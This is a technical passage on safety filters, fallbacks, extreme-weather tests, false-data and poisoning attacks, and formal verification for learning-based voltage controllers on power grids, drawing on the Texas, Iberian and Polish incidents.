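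The researchers also tried a simpler shield with fixed rules, which often made matters worse. Its strong corrections for high glucose overshot, and the resulting low glucose triggered extra meals, which raised glucose again. An overly strong fallback on the feeder would cause the same kind of oscillation.

The predictive shield's guarantee depends on the forecast's accuracy. If the forecast is too high by more than 10 mg/dL at most 1% of the time, an action that passes the 80 mg/dL threshold has at least a 99% chance of keeping glucose above 70 mg/dL for two hours. A feeder controller takes 288 actions a day, so a filter with that reliability could still pass almost three unsafe actions daily. The shield also makes risky actions less likely without forbidding them, so the policy can still choose an action that fails the check.

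### When the filter itself fails

A filter can also fail because its measurements are wrong. Suppose that the voltage reading is stuck at 1.00 while the true voltage is 1.04. Without a margin for disturbances, the filter allows up to 1.25 megavars, which raises the true voltage to 1.09 on the longer route, just below the relay threshold of 1.10. If the policy and the filter share a sensor, the filter cannot catch mistakes that the sensor causes. A second meter helps, as do checks on whether a reading is recent and plausible. (The section on falsified data covers deliberate tampering.)

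Sometimes the controller has no safe action left. If the inverters are already absorbing their full 6 megavars and the voltage is 1.05, the controller cannot stop a further rise. In such a case, AdapSafe relaxes the limit and the Grid2Op shield takes no action. Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a fallback controller ready, but on the feeder it would have the same inverters and could not stop the rise either. The best response would be to hold the inverters at full absorption and send a request to reduce solar output, which engineers would have to arrange in advance.

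Repeated switching is a milder failure. If the learning controller keeps pushing towards a limit, control passes back and forth between it and the fallback. This wears out equipment and, as the previous section showed, can cause instability. The remedy is a stricter condition for returning control to the learning controller, as in the operating domain and the microgrid experiments. Some designs keep the fallback in control until an operator has found out what went wrong.

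The most serious failure is a fallback that cannot handle the emergency that triggered it. Suppose the feeder's fallback has a gain of 3, which works well on the normal route. A storm damages that route, so operators switch to the longer one. The storm also cuts off the signals from the switches, so the learning controller hands over to the fallback. As the previous section showed, a gain of 3 on the longer route makes every error grow, so the fallback is unstable.

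Simpler fallbacks have similar weaknesses. Setting the reactive power to zero leaves the voltage at 0.94 when demand is 3 MW. Holding the last setting works until demand changes. A gain of 1 is safe on both routes, so it is a better choice than either of these fallbacks, provided the inverters can still measure their own voltage. Engineers should test the fallback in the conditions likely to trigger it, because it may never run in ordinary ones.

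They should also list the times when the fallback must not act. The F-16 system's requirements put "do no harm" ahead of preventing collisions and forbid automatic recovery during landing or aerial refuelling. For a controller that switches power lines, a similar rule would stop the fallback from reconnecting a line while a crew is working on it.

### Counting interventions

The filter intervenes when it classifies the controller's proposed action as unsafe. If interventions become more frequent, safety depends more heavily on the filter, even though the voltage record may still show no breaches. For example, if the filter misses one unsafe proposal in a thousand, the feeder has a breach about every 333 days when the controller makes three unsafe proposals a day, and about every 33 days when it makes thirty.

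The count of rejected actions may rise because the learning algorithm has made the policy worse, the grid has changed, or a sensor is drifting. Engineers can narrow down the cause by running an older, frozen version of the policy on the same data without letting it act. If the filter would reject the old version's actions just as often, the cause is probably in the grid or the sensors. If the filter would accept them, the recent updates are the more likely cause, and the owner can stop the learning while engineers investigate.

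A low count can be misleading, because the filter may be switched off or its model may wrongly treat unsafe actions as safe. On the feeder's third route, where X is 1.0, the filter would keep accepting actions that break the limit, and the count would not rise. Owners should therefore also compare each predicted voltage with the voltage measured afterwards. If an action of 0.0375 raises the voltage by 0.0375 with no disturbance, X is 1.0, which is outside the assumed range. Disturbances make this estimate less accurate, so the owner would need several readings or a larger test action to be sure.

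Another risk is that people may turn the filter off if it intervenes unnecessarily too often. During the development of the F-16 system, one pilot said that pilots would probably disable it after a single false recovery. Its designers therefore asked test pilots to fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to, and used the results to make the system start its recovery later than an alert pilot would. A grid operator could similarly replay past events and compare when the filter intervenes with when experienced staff would have stepped in.

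## Learning from extreme weather and grid disturbances

The hardest days for a grid often have no close precedent, so operators have no similar event to replay, and a controller fitted to data is least reliable. The blackouts in Texas in February 2021 and in Spain and Portugal in April 2025 are examples. Learning controllers caused neither blackout, but both events show the conditions such a controller would have to handle.

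### Outside the range of the data

When an input falls outside the range of the training data, a model has to extrapolate, and its output depends more on the form of its equations than on evidence. Suppose the feeder controller from the first section, which sets its reactive power equal to a demand forecast, uses a forecast based on temperature. The coldest hour in the training data was −5 °C, with a demand of 3 MW, and demand had been rising by 0.1 MW for each degree of cooling. Below −5 °C, the heat pumps on this feeder switch on electric backup heaters, so demand rises by 0.4 MW per degree and reaches 5.8 MW at −12 °C.

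A model whose output levels off at the edge of its data forecasts 3 MW, and the voltage falls to 0.944. A model that continues the straight line forecasts 3.7 MW, and the voltage is 0.958. The second result is inside the safe set only by luck, because neither model had any data on the backup heaters. If the inverters had capacity left, a controller that also measures the voltage would correct the error at its next action. That is a good reason to base fast control on measurements and to use forecasts mainly for planning.

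The best experiments on extrapolation come from weather forecasting, where neural networks trained on decades of past weather now compete with physics-based simulations. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, retrained one such network, FourCastNet, after removing every sample that contained a strong tropical cyclone (roughly Category 3 to 5). For comparison, they trained another version after removing the same number of samples without strong cyclones. They tested both on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

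The comparison version forecast these storms fairly well but somewhat underestimated their strength. The version trained without strong cyclones did much worse, and when it started from a storm stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, nearly all of the comparison version's forecasts reached a central pressure below 970 hPa, the threshold for Category 5, while the other version's forecasts all stayed above 980 hPa. Yet the two versions were about equally accurate on everyday weather and weaker cyclones. A reviewer who checked only average accuracy would have approved both, and nothing in the bad forecasts indicated that they were wrong.

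Sun and colleagues also removed strong cyclones from the training data one ocean basin at a time. The network still had some success with the strongest storms in that basin, apparently because it had learned from similar ones elsewhere. Winter storms outside the tropics can have equally low central pressure, but they did not help because a different mechanism drives them. By the same reasoning, records of another utility's ice storm could be useful for training if the two grids fail in the same way, but similar temperatures alone would not be enough.

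*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tested existing AI models on events that broke local records. Most of the models had lower temperature errors on average than HRES, the European weather centre's high-resolution physics-based forecast, but HRES was better on record heat, cold and wind at almost all forecast ranges. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the record, as if their output levelled off near a maximum, like that of the model on the feeder. The models also tended to be wrong about the same events, so averaging several of them helps less than it would if their errors were independent.

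### Training on the average error

Forecasting models are usually trained to minimise an average error, which gives rare events little weight, as in training with soft limits. Suppose a demand forecast for the feeder is wrong by 4 MW on one stormy day in ten years. This adds 16/3,650, or about 0.0044, to the average squared error. Reducing the error on ordinary days from 0.30 to 0.29 MW lowers the average by 0.0059, so training favours this small improvement over eliminating the storm-day error. *NWP-based deep learning for tropical cyclone intensity prediction* (2025) makes the same criticism of global AI weather models, whose training rewards accuracy over the whole atmosphere and gives little weight to local extremes.

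Minimising the squared error also makes the forecast an average of the possible outcomes, even with unlimited data. If there is a 90% chance that demand will be 2 MW and a 10% chance that it will be 6 MW, the forecast is 2.4 MW. Supplying 2.4 megavars leaves the voltage at 0.928 if the high demand occurs. Any setting from 3.5 to 4.5 megavars would keep the voltage inside the safe set in both cases, but the controller needs information about both possible demands and their consequences to find such a setting.

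Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, argue that much of the AI models' apparent weakness on extremes comes from an unfair comparison. HRES produces one physically possible outcome, while an AI model trained on squared error produces an average. They therefore compared ensembles, sets of forecasts that together give probabilities, for heat over land in 2022. Between 39 and 45% of record temperatures were higher than every forecast in the European physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17% for Google's WeatherNext 2.

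The AI models' advantage was smaller at weather stations, where 62 to 63% of records exceeded every physics-based forecast and 50 to 52% exceeded every AI forecast. Which cases count as records also depends on the dataset. Two standard reconstructions of the 2022 weather contained about 623,000 and 796,000 record-breaking cases but had only 317,000 in common, and against one of them the AI models lost much of their lead. Wessel and colleagues studied one variable in one year and do not rule out that AI models extrapolate badly.

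The two sets of results can both be right. Sun and colleagues removed a whole class of storm from the training data, whereas a temperature that breaks the July record in London may be ordinary in Madrid, so a global model may have learned from similar heat there. A controller trained on one feeder has no data from other feeders to learn from.

Results for cyclones are similarly mixed. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that WeatherNext 2 (FGN in the paper) located storms better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 cyclones in 2025. However, it underestimated their peak winds, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average. Wind force on a power line grows with the square of the wind speed, so a forecast 10% too low understates the force by 19%. A utility could reasonably use the AI model to decide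 where to send repair crews and the physics-based ensemble to estimate the damage.

### Texas, February 2021

Weather forecasting was not the main failure in Texas. *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (FERC, 2021) reports that ERCOT was already preparing for the cold on 8 February, a week before the worst of it. FERC, the US energy regulator, investigated the event with NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid. Zhang and colleagues note that AI weather models also forecast this storm well in later tests, but did worse than HRES on that summer's heatwave in the Pacific Northwest.

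Planners underestimated how the February 2021 cold would affect power plants and customers in Texas. ERCOT's most extreme planning case for that winter had a peak demand of about 67,000 MW and about 14,000 MW of plant outages. Demand would have reached nearly 77,000 MW if operators had not cut customers off. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), from the FERC and NERC inquiry, reports that an average of 34,000 MW of generation was out of service for more than two days, nearly half of the highest winter demand ERCOT had recorded up to then. Frozen equipment and interrupted fuel supplies caused most of these outages.

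Early on 15 February, the frequency fell to about 59.3 Hz and stayed below 59.4 Hz for more than four minutes. After nine minutes below that level, relays would have disconnected many more generators and could have brought down the whole grid. Operators prevented this by cutting off customers. *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures*, American City & County's summary of the inquiry, puts the cuts at 20,000 MW and reports that more than 4.5 million people lost power, some for four days.

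A simulator that draws each plant's outages independently would almost never produce such a day. American Public Power Association (2026) reports NERC's finding that conventional plants were unexpectedly out of service 9.2% of the time in 2025. In a fleet of 100 equal units that fail independently at that rate, the chance of 30 or more being out at once is about 4 in a billion. Cold weather makes plants fail together. It also raises demand, ices up instruments and interrupts communications, so a controller loses capacity and information when it needs both. FERC counts the Texas storm as the fourth cold-weather event in ten years to jeopardise the US grid, and the 2011 event had also shut down power plants and gas facilities together. Engineers designing a test for a Texas controller in 2020 could therefore have included combined failures based on past events.

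### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

The Iberian blackout, described in the first section, was harder to foresee. ENTSO-E calls it the first of its kind, because no earlier blackout on the continental European grid had involved rising voltage and generators disconnecting in a cascade, so no amount of historical data from that grid would have included an example to learn from.

The usual measurements also gave little warning. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* reports that, one minute before the blackout, the 400 kV network was below 420 kV with no notable oscillation. A controller whose operating domain was defined by those two quantities would still have been within it. The problem was a shortage of equipment that could respond. According to EPRI, a US electricity research institute, a generator had become unavailable the night before and was not replaced, and fewer voltage-controlling units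 were scheduled than on any other day of 2025. A voltage controller's operating domain should therefore include the voltage, the reactive power still available nearby, and how fast that reactive power can respond.

*Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) attributes the event directly to overlooked interactions between oscillations and voltage stability. A controller rewarded for damping oscillations would probably learn the voltage-raising measures that the operators used, because those measures had always worked and the training data would not show the risk they posed to voltage stability. The automatic load shedding had a similar flaw, because disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage. ENTSO-E recommends updating such emergency schemes to deal with fast voltage changes.

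A simulator based on the grid's rules would also have been too optimistic. ENTSO-E found that many protection settings differed from the requirements or did not suit the system's needs, and that some conventional generators supplied less voltage support than the rules required. One inverter company also reported that small units, such as household solar panels, had disconnected. A policy trained in a simulator where every generator follows the rules could depend on support that some real generators don't provide. Engineers need recordings of how plants, at least the large ones, responded to past disturbances.

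The tools that failed here were conventional, so these failures are not an argument for conventional tools over learned ones. EPRI points out that planning simulations are only as good as their models, and that the software that operators use to assess security often runs every five or ten minutes. The example feeder's controller also acts every five minutes, so it could have acted at most once during the 24-second collapse. A controller this slow can help only by keeping reactive power in reserve beforehand, and it will not learn to do this unless the reward used in training accounts for the rare occasions when the reserve is needed.

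### Adapting to an emergency

The lockdowns of spring 2020 are a strong argument for adaptive models. When offices and factories closed, forecasts based on the weather and the calendar suddenly overestimated electricity demand. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2021) showed on French data that models whose parameters kept adjusting had much smaller errors than conventional ones.

But France began to lift its lockdown after 55 days, and by then an adaptive model had learned the lockdown demand. Suppose that the feeder's noon demand drops by 3 MW for 55 days and then returns to its old level. The slow learner from the first section corrects 5% of its error each day. The voltage is outside the safe set for the first four noons of the lockdown. By the end, the estimate has absorbed 94% of the change, so the voltage is outside the safe set for another three noons when the old demand returns. Slow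 learning protected the feeder against a one-day storm in the first section, but it can't protect it against a change that lasts this long. Restoring the version from before the lockdown would help, and an owner could have planned for this because governments announced the end dates in advance.

Emergencies can also produce misleading data. In Texas, meters recorded how much electricity customers received during the power cuts, which was far less than they wanted. A model retrained on those readings would predict only moderate demand in extreme cold.

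Suppose customers on the feeder want 6 MW on a very cold morning, but operators have cut half of them off and the meter shows 3 MW. If that is the only such morning in the data, a retrained model may forecast 3 MW for the next one. The controller then supplies 3 megavars for a demand of 6 MW, and the voltage falls to 0.94. Stopping parameter updates while the fallback is in control does not prevent this if a nightly retraining job later reads the same records. Someone has to mark the hours with cuts, then either leave them out of the training data or add an estimate of the missing demand.

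### Several controllers on one grid

Most of the tests described so far involve one learning controller on a grid where everything else behaves as before. The research organisation RAND ran thousands of simulations of a grid with several operators and gradually increased the number who used AI. The grid performed well at first but worse once enough operators had AI. Those with AI chose from a much wider range of actions, which those without it struggled to interpret and respond to. RAND's summary doesn't include the number of operators at which the decline began, and the results depend heavily on how the researchers model people's decisions. Even so, they suggest that a controller can pass tests on its own and still make the grid worse for other operators.

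A simpler version of the problem can occur on the feeder. A gain of 2 is safe on both routes. If a second owner installs a controller with the same gain and both controllers correct the same voltage at the same time, their combined gain is 4. On the normal route, each step then multiplies the error by −0.6, so the error still shrinks. On the longer route, the factor is −2.2, and an error of 0.01 leaves the safe set within three steps. Neither owner would find this fault by testing one controller alone.

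### Cases for the test set

New disturbances also keep appearing. The American Public Power Association reports that data centres twice cut their demand by more than 1,000 MW in 2025, and by more than 100 MW many other times. The table lists tests for the feeder based on these events and those above. Where the table gives no route, the normal one applies.

| Case | Test on the feeder | What to check |
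|---|---|---|
| Weather beyond the record | Temperatures 2, 5 and 8 °C below the coldest in the training data | How fast the error grows, and at which step the voltage first leaves the safe set |
| Combined failure | Demand of 6 MW, half the inverters out of service and readings ten minutes old | The best possible voltage is 0.94, so the system should hold full output and request a cut in demand |
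| Fast overvoltage | The substation voltage rises by 0.06 in 20 seconds | Whether the inverters' own local response acts before the controller's next step |
| Sudden loss of load | A 4 MW data centre disconnects when total demand is 5 MW and the inverters supply 5 megavars | The voltage jumps to 1.08, and local control has to bring it down before relays act |
| Power cuts and recovery | Half the customers lose power for two days, then all reconnect at once | Whether the cuts changed the parameters, and the voltage on the next cold morning |
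| Long temporary change | Demand is 3 MW lower for 55 days, then returns | Breaches at the end of the period as well as at the start |
| Second learning controller | Another controller with a gain of 2 corrects the same voltage on the longer route | Growing oscillations |

Each test of an adaptive controller should include the weeks before and after the event, because the controller's parameters when the event begins depend on the recent past, and the damage may appear only afterwards. Engineers should also vary the order of events, since a cold spell just after a lockdown is a different test from a cold spell alone.

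Where the record contains no event severe enough, engineers can construct one. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, until a weather model turned it west like Hurricane Sandy in 2012. The resulting storm had a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. They produced similar storms from four other hurricanes. The method yields a plausible storm, not its probability, and a utility still has to work out which lines and plants the storm would disable. (The section on verification covers how to estimate the probability of rare failures, and the next section covers deliberate attacks.)

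An owner with only one severe storm on record can use Sun and colleagues' approach, which is to train a version of the controller without that storm, test it on the storm, and then decide whether to trust the training method. The version that goes into service can learn from the storm too, but its good performance on that storm would then be little evidence of how it will handle the next one.

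## Preparing for falsified data and attacks

Someone can also falsify readings on purpose, which can mislead an adaptive controller in two ways. False measurements can cause a wrong action now, and false data can change what the controller learns and so cause wrong actions later. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Security of Smart Grid* (2024) uses the term evasion for attacks on a model's current inputs and poisoning for attacks on its training data.

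If the feeder voltage is really 1.00 but the controller keeps reading 0.94, it adds 1 megavar, the maximum allowed per action, every five minutes. The third action takes the true voltage to 1.06. On the longer route, the second action takes it to 1.08. A safety filter that relies on the same reading would allow every step.

Poisoning can do harm after the false readings have stopped. In the first section, one stormy noon with a demand of 6 MW made the fast learner break the voltage limit the next day. A single false reading of 6 MW would have the same effect, even if every reading the next day was correct.

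Digge, Vanelli and colleagues (2026) prove in *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* that, for a general class of linear systems, falsified records can lead an engineer to design a controller that appears stable but destabilises the real plant. They did not test this on a grid. *Data Poisoning* (2024), a review of such attacks on power grids, lists milder effects as well, including stalled learning, financial losses and higher peak demand.

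### Checking measurements against a grid model

Control centres already screen their measurements for errors. They collect more measurements than they need to work out the state of the grid, so the extra ones serve as a check. A program called a state estimator looks for the voltages and angles *x* that best fit all the measurements, by minimising

J = Σᵢ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²,

where zᵢ is a measurement, hᵢ(x) is the value the grid model gives for it, and σᵢ is the meter's usual error. With only ordinary noise, J averages the number of measurements minus the number of unknowns. If it is much larger, at least one measurement is probably wrong.

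The feeder equation, v = 1 − 0.02*d* + 0.02*q*, allows a small version of this check. With a demand of 2 MW and 2 megavars from the inverters, the voltage should be 1.00, so the check would flag a reading of 0.94. But if the demand meter also falsely reads 5 MW, the equation gives exactly 0.94, and the check finds nothing wrong because the readings match a state that the feeder could be in.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) showed in *False data injection attacks against state estimation in electric power grids* that this weakness also exists in full-size state estimators. Their attacker needed to know the grid's configuration and control meters in protected places such as substations, and they discuss how such constraints limit the attack in practice. Xiao and Weng (2026) argue in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* that secrecy about the grid is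 not a complete defence. Any check of this kind measures how far the readings are from a physically possible state, so it cannot detect false readings that are close to one, however the attacker produced them.

Training a detector on known attacks may not help it catch new kinds either. *Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2026) tested five machine-learning detectors on a 14-bus grid, using a score that combines missed attacks and false alarms (1 is perfect). Four scored at least 0.989 on the older type of attack they had trained on, but zero on false data generated by a neural network.

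The researchers found that the neural network's false data reproduced the pattern of the real measurements without their noise, so J was about 8 instead of the usual 41. The standard check looks only for values of J that are too high. A check that also looks for values that are too low scored 0.97, and it worked equally well after lines were switched, without retraining. However, the score of a similar two-sided check fell to about 0.64 when the errors of different meters were correlated. The researchers leave attackers who imitate the noise to future work. On the worst-affected line, the undetected false data typically shifted the estimated power flow by about 16%.

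### Targeted errors and random noise

Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations*, compared random noise with deliberately chosen errors of the same size. They altered the controllers' inputs by at most 5% on a normalised scale. The table gives the results for a voltage task on a 39-bus grid, for a predictive controller with an approximate grid model and for two reinforcement learning controllers trained with standard methods:

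| Average reward (closer to zero is better) | True inputs | Random noise | Targeted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive controller | −1.41 | −1.55 | −2.44 |
| Learning controller (PPO) | −2.91 | −1.72 | −15.44 |
| Learning controller (A2C) | −1.42 | −2.22 | −8.21 |

The targeted errors made the learning controllers' scores more than five times worse. The PPO controller did better with random noise than without it, which suggests that chance had a large effect on these averages. On a 6-bus grid, random noise alone seriously harmed the performance of the same type of controller, while the predictive controller's performance barely changed under either disturbance. In a third task, switching lines to prevent overloads, the average reward fell from 202 to 169 with random noise and to 42 with targeted errors. Chen and colleagues chose the errors without access to the controllers' parameters,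 so keeping those parameters secret is not enough to prevent such attacks.

*Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (Chung and Zhang, 2026) simulated a 123-bus feeder with 20 solar plants and a learning controller that acted once an hour. Over 50 simulated days, the feeder had 650 voltage violations when the controller received true readings. A simple attack on the voltage readings raised this to 3,000, and a more refined one raised it to 5,437. The refined attack pushed fewer than half of the readings to the maximum permitted error, compared with 92% for the simple one, so the size of an error is a poor guide to the harm it does.

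Chung and Zhang then trained new controllers on falsified readings, a defence called adversarial training. The controller trained against the refined attack had no violations under either attack. The one trained against the simple attack had none under that attack but 257 under the refined one. Neither performed worse than the original controller on true readings. The defence takes more computing time. The controller trained against the refined attack also operated its equipment about 40% more often under the simple attack than under the refined one, which adds wear.

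The tests used the same two attack methods and the same maximum error, 0.1, as the training, so they do not show how the controller would perform under other methods or larger errors. If the 0.1 is in per unit, as is usual for voltage, it is twice the permitted deviation of 5%, and a simple plausibility check, which Chung and Zhang do not include, might have caught many of the false readings.

Other studies report much smaller effects, mostly because they test milder disturbances. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids* (Hoppe, Bouchkati and colleagues, 2026) tested a learning controller on a model of a real local grid. The controller removed 98.9% of the total violation, and ordinary measurement noise barely changed that, though errors in the grid model did more harm. In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025),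 a controller on a 14-bus grid still lasted about 95% of its normal time under one disturbance setting. Results like these are not adequate evidence of security for owners unless the disturbances were chosen to do as much harm as possible.

### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms, attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturing company and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. CERT Polska, the national team that investigated, describes the attacks in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026). The attackers damaged the devices that connect the wind and solar farms to the distribution operator. The farms kept generating, but the operator could no longer monitor or control them remotely. At the heat plant, security software blocked a program designed to destroy data, and the heat supply continued.

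The attack did not affect the stability of the Polish grid. According to CERT Polska, the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation at the farms, but even losing all 30 would not have destabilised the grid at the time. In two cases, they also disabled protection relays. A safety argument that relies on relays to limit the damage from a bad controller therefore has to cover attacks on both the controller and the relays.

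A second heat and power plant, which serves about 50,000 residents, was hit on the same day. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), its steam turbine and water treatment system shut down briefly, but the heat supply continued. Maintenance was under way, and staff at first blamed a contractor's mistake. The investigation took more than three months.

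The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* reports that the attacks on the other sites were formally attributed to Russia's Federal Security Service in July 2026, and that plant staff began restoring systems while the attackers were still active.

Neither of CERT Polska's accounts describes a learning controller or falsified measurements used to mislead one. The attackers wanted to destroy equipment and data. Even so, an adaptive controller at the second plant could have learned from the shutdown as if it were normal operation, because nobody knew that it was an attack. Owners should keep data from any unexplained fault out of training until someone has found the cause. They should also wait until the attackers are out of the network before letting the controller learn again. (The section on drift covers how to tell an attack from a lasting change.)

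### Defences and their costs

None of the experiments above tested independent sensors, signed readings or delayed learning on a grid controller. The case for them rests on engineering reasoning, and each has drawbacks.

A second voltage meter helps only if its readings reach the controller by a separate path. In Poland, the attackers reached the second heat plant from a wind farm, through a private cellular network that both sites used. CERT Polska now advises owners to treat such networks as untrusted. If two meters disagree, operators know that something is wrong but not which meter to believe. A third meter can help them decide, but every extra meter needs maintenance and gives an attacker another device to target.

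Checking readings against physics costs less because it uses existing measurements. In the example at the start of this section, the reading stayed at 0.94 after the controller had added 1 megavar. Adding that much should have raised the voltage by at least 0.02, or 0.01 after allowing for disturbances. The owner could therefore detect the problem after one action, while the true voltage was still at most 1.05. However, a check that wrongly rejects 5% of normal readings would raise about 14 false alarms a day on one feeder, and operators might start to ignore them.

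The owner can also limit how much any one reading affects the controller. If three meters read 1.00, 1.01 and 0.94, a controller that uses the middle value acts on 1.00. But it would ignore the low reading even if it were real, for instance because of a fault at the end of one street.

Slow learning gives people more time to notice poisoning but does not stop it. If the demand meter always reads 3 MW too high, the fast learner's estimate becomes wrong enough to take the voltage out of the safe set after two updates, and the slow learner's after 35. If the voltage meter still works, people can use the feeder equation to detect the false demand on the first day, because a demand of 5 MW with 2 megavars from the inverters should give a voltage of 0.94, but the meter reads 1.00.

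Gated learning goes further by holding back new data until it passes checks. A seven-day hold would give the owner time to investigate, but it would delay adaptation to real changes. In the first section's example, the slow learner was outside the safe set at noon on ten days after rooftop solar changed the feeder's demand, and the hold would raise that to 17.

A digital signature shows which device sent a reading and that nobody altered it on the way. It cannot show that the device measured correctly, and someone has to manage the keys and replace equipment too old to use them. Signature checks also have to be switched on. Some of the damaged Polish devices could check the signature on new firmware, their built-in software, but CERT Polska found that none had the check enabled. A flaw in the check could have let the attackers bypass it anyway.

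If these defences fail, the fallback controller should not use the suspect data. The feeder's fallback with a gain of 1 avoids that data if each inverter measures its own voltage. According to *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure*, communication makes control more flexible and accurate than local readings alone allow, so control performs somewhat worse while the fallback runs. The attacker must also be unable to reach the local meter, and the damage to equipment at the Polish sites shows that this is not guaranteed.

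Saman Zonouz's laboratory has tricked AI systems with false data in several studies. In Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026), he describes a similar goal, a grid that keeps operating safely even when an AI system in it is compromised.

### An opponent who chooses the moment

A failure rate measured under ordinary conditions applies only if bad combinations of readings occur by chance. If the feeder controller mishandles one combination in 10,000, it will take a bad action by chance about every 35 days. An attacker who finds that combination can produce it on demand, and can wait for a cold evening when the inverters have no capacity left.

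Multiplying probabilities fails for the same reason. Two independent safeguards that each fail 1% of the time would fail together once in 10,000 cases, but an attacker can disable both at once. Past attack rates are also a weak guide to future ones, because AI models became much more capable of attacking computer systems in 2026. In September of that year, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model to reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

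A more useful claim states how much falsification the controller can withstand. Suppose an attacker can shift each voltage reading by up to δ in either direction, on top of disturbances of 0.01. Without the cap on each action, and with enough inverter capacity, the largest voltage error is

(kXδ + 0.01) / (1 − |1 − kX|).

With a gain of 1, the voltage stays in the safe set on both routes if δ is at most 0.025. With a gain of 2, the limit is about 0.006, because on the longer route each correction overshoots and false readings can make the overshoot larger. Without false readings, the two gains have the same worst error across the two routes, 0.025. An update that raised the gain from 1 to 2 could therefore pass every test with ordinary disturbances while removing three quarters of the controller's tolerance to false readings.

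## Verifying and stress-testing each version before release

An update can pass every ordinary test and still be worse than the version it replaces, so engineers need to look for each frozen version's worst behaviour. They can try to prove that a limit holds for every input in a stated range, count hours of operation without a failure, or use simulation to search for failures too rare to wait for.

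### Proving a limit for every input

Formal verification bounds a neural network's output for every input in a range, including inputs nobody has tried, whereas a test run checks one input at a time.

Two neurons on the feeder are enough to show how this works. In many networks, each neuron passes on a positive input unchanged and puts out zero otherwise. Let e be the voltage error, v − 1, and suppose that the policy is

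h₁ = max(0, e), h₂ = max(0, −e), u = −h₁ + h₂.

This is the proportional rule with a gain of 1. The engineer wants to prove that, on the longer route (X = 0.8), the next error e + 0.8u + w is at most 0.05 for every e from −0.05 to 0.05 and every disturbance w up to 0.01.

Interval arithmetic, the simplest method, tracks only the smallest and largest values of each quantity. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 0.05, so u lies between −0.05 and 0.05, and the next error could be as large as 0.05 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.10. The proof fails because this sum combines the highest voltage with the action the policy takes at the lowest.

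Bound propagation avoids most of this by recording how each quantity depends on e. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain the version used in a leading verification tool. It encloses each neuron's output between two straight lines. Here h₂ is never above 0.5(0.05 − e), and h₁ is never below se for any slope s between 0 and 1. The next error is therefore at most

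e − 0.8se + 0.4(0.05 − e) + 0.01 = (0.6 − 0.8s)e + 0.03.

With s = 0, this bound reaches 0.06, which is too loose to prove the property. With s = 0.75, the terms in e cancel and the bound is 0.03, which proves it. The tool searches for good slopes automatically. The same calculation with the signs reversed covers the lower voltage limit.

The tool can find the true worst case, 0.02, by splitting the range at e = 0. On each half, one neuron is off and the other passes its input on unchanged, so the calculation is exact. Repeated splitting of this kind is called branch and bound.

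Mixed-integer programming reaches the same answer by giving each neuron a switch r that is either 0 or 1. For a neuron with input z between l and m (l negative, m positive) and output h, the constraints are

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ mr, h ≤ z − l(1 − r).

Setting a neuron's switch r to 0 forces h to zero, and setting it to 1 forces h to equal z. A solver then looks for the largest next error over all inputs and switch settings. The number of possible settings grows from four with two neurons to about 10⁴⁵ with 150, although the solver can rule out most without trying them.

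Suppose an overnight update adds a third neuron, max(0, e − 0.045), with a weight of 20. Below a voltage of 1.045, the new version behaves like the old one. At 1.05, it adds 1 megavar instead of removing 1, and the next voltage can reach 1.10, where the overvoltage relay trips. The cap of 1 megavar per action does not prevent this. Under the old version, the voltage never rose above 1.025, so replaying its entire log through the new version would show no difference. A verifier would find the fault and return a voltage that triggers it.

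Li and colleagues' tool returns one of three results: verified, falsified (with an input that breaks the limit) or unknown (if time runs out). For a release decision, an unknown result should count as a failure.

### Results on power-system networks

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, introduced this approach to power systems. Their networks classified operating points as safe or unsafe, and mixed-integer programming found the largest region around a given point in which the classification could not change. On a 9-bus grid, finding one such region took up to about 14 minutes for a network with three layers of 50 neurons. Setting 80% of the network's weights to zero and retraining it cut this to about two seconds and lowered accuracy by half a percentage point. On a 162-bus grid, with four layers of 100 neurons, the solver had not finished after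 50 minutes for the full network, but took about half a minute or less for the sparse version.

The proofs concern the network's outputs, which can still be wrong about the grid. On the 9-bus grid, the thinned network was proven to classify every point within 32.7% of the input range in each direction from zero load and generation as safe, but the region that was really safe extended only 31.7%. A reviewer therefore needs to check the proof against a physical calculation.

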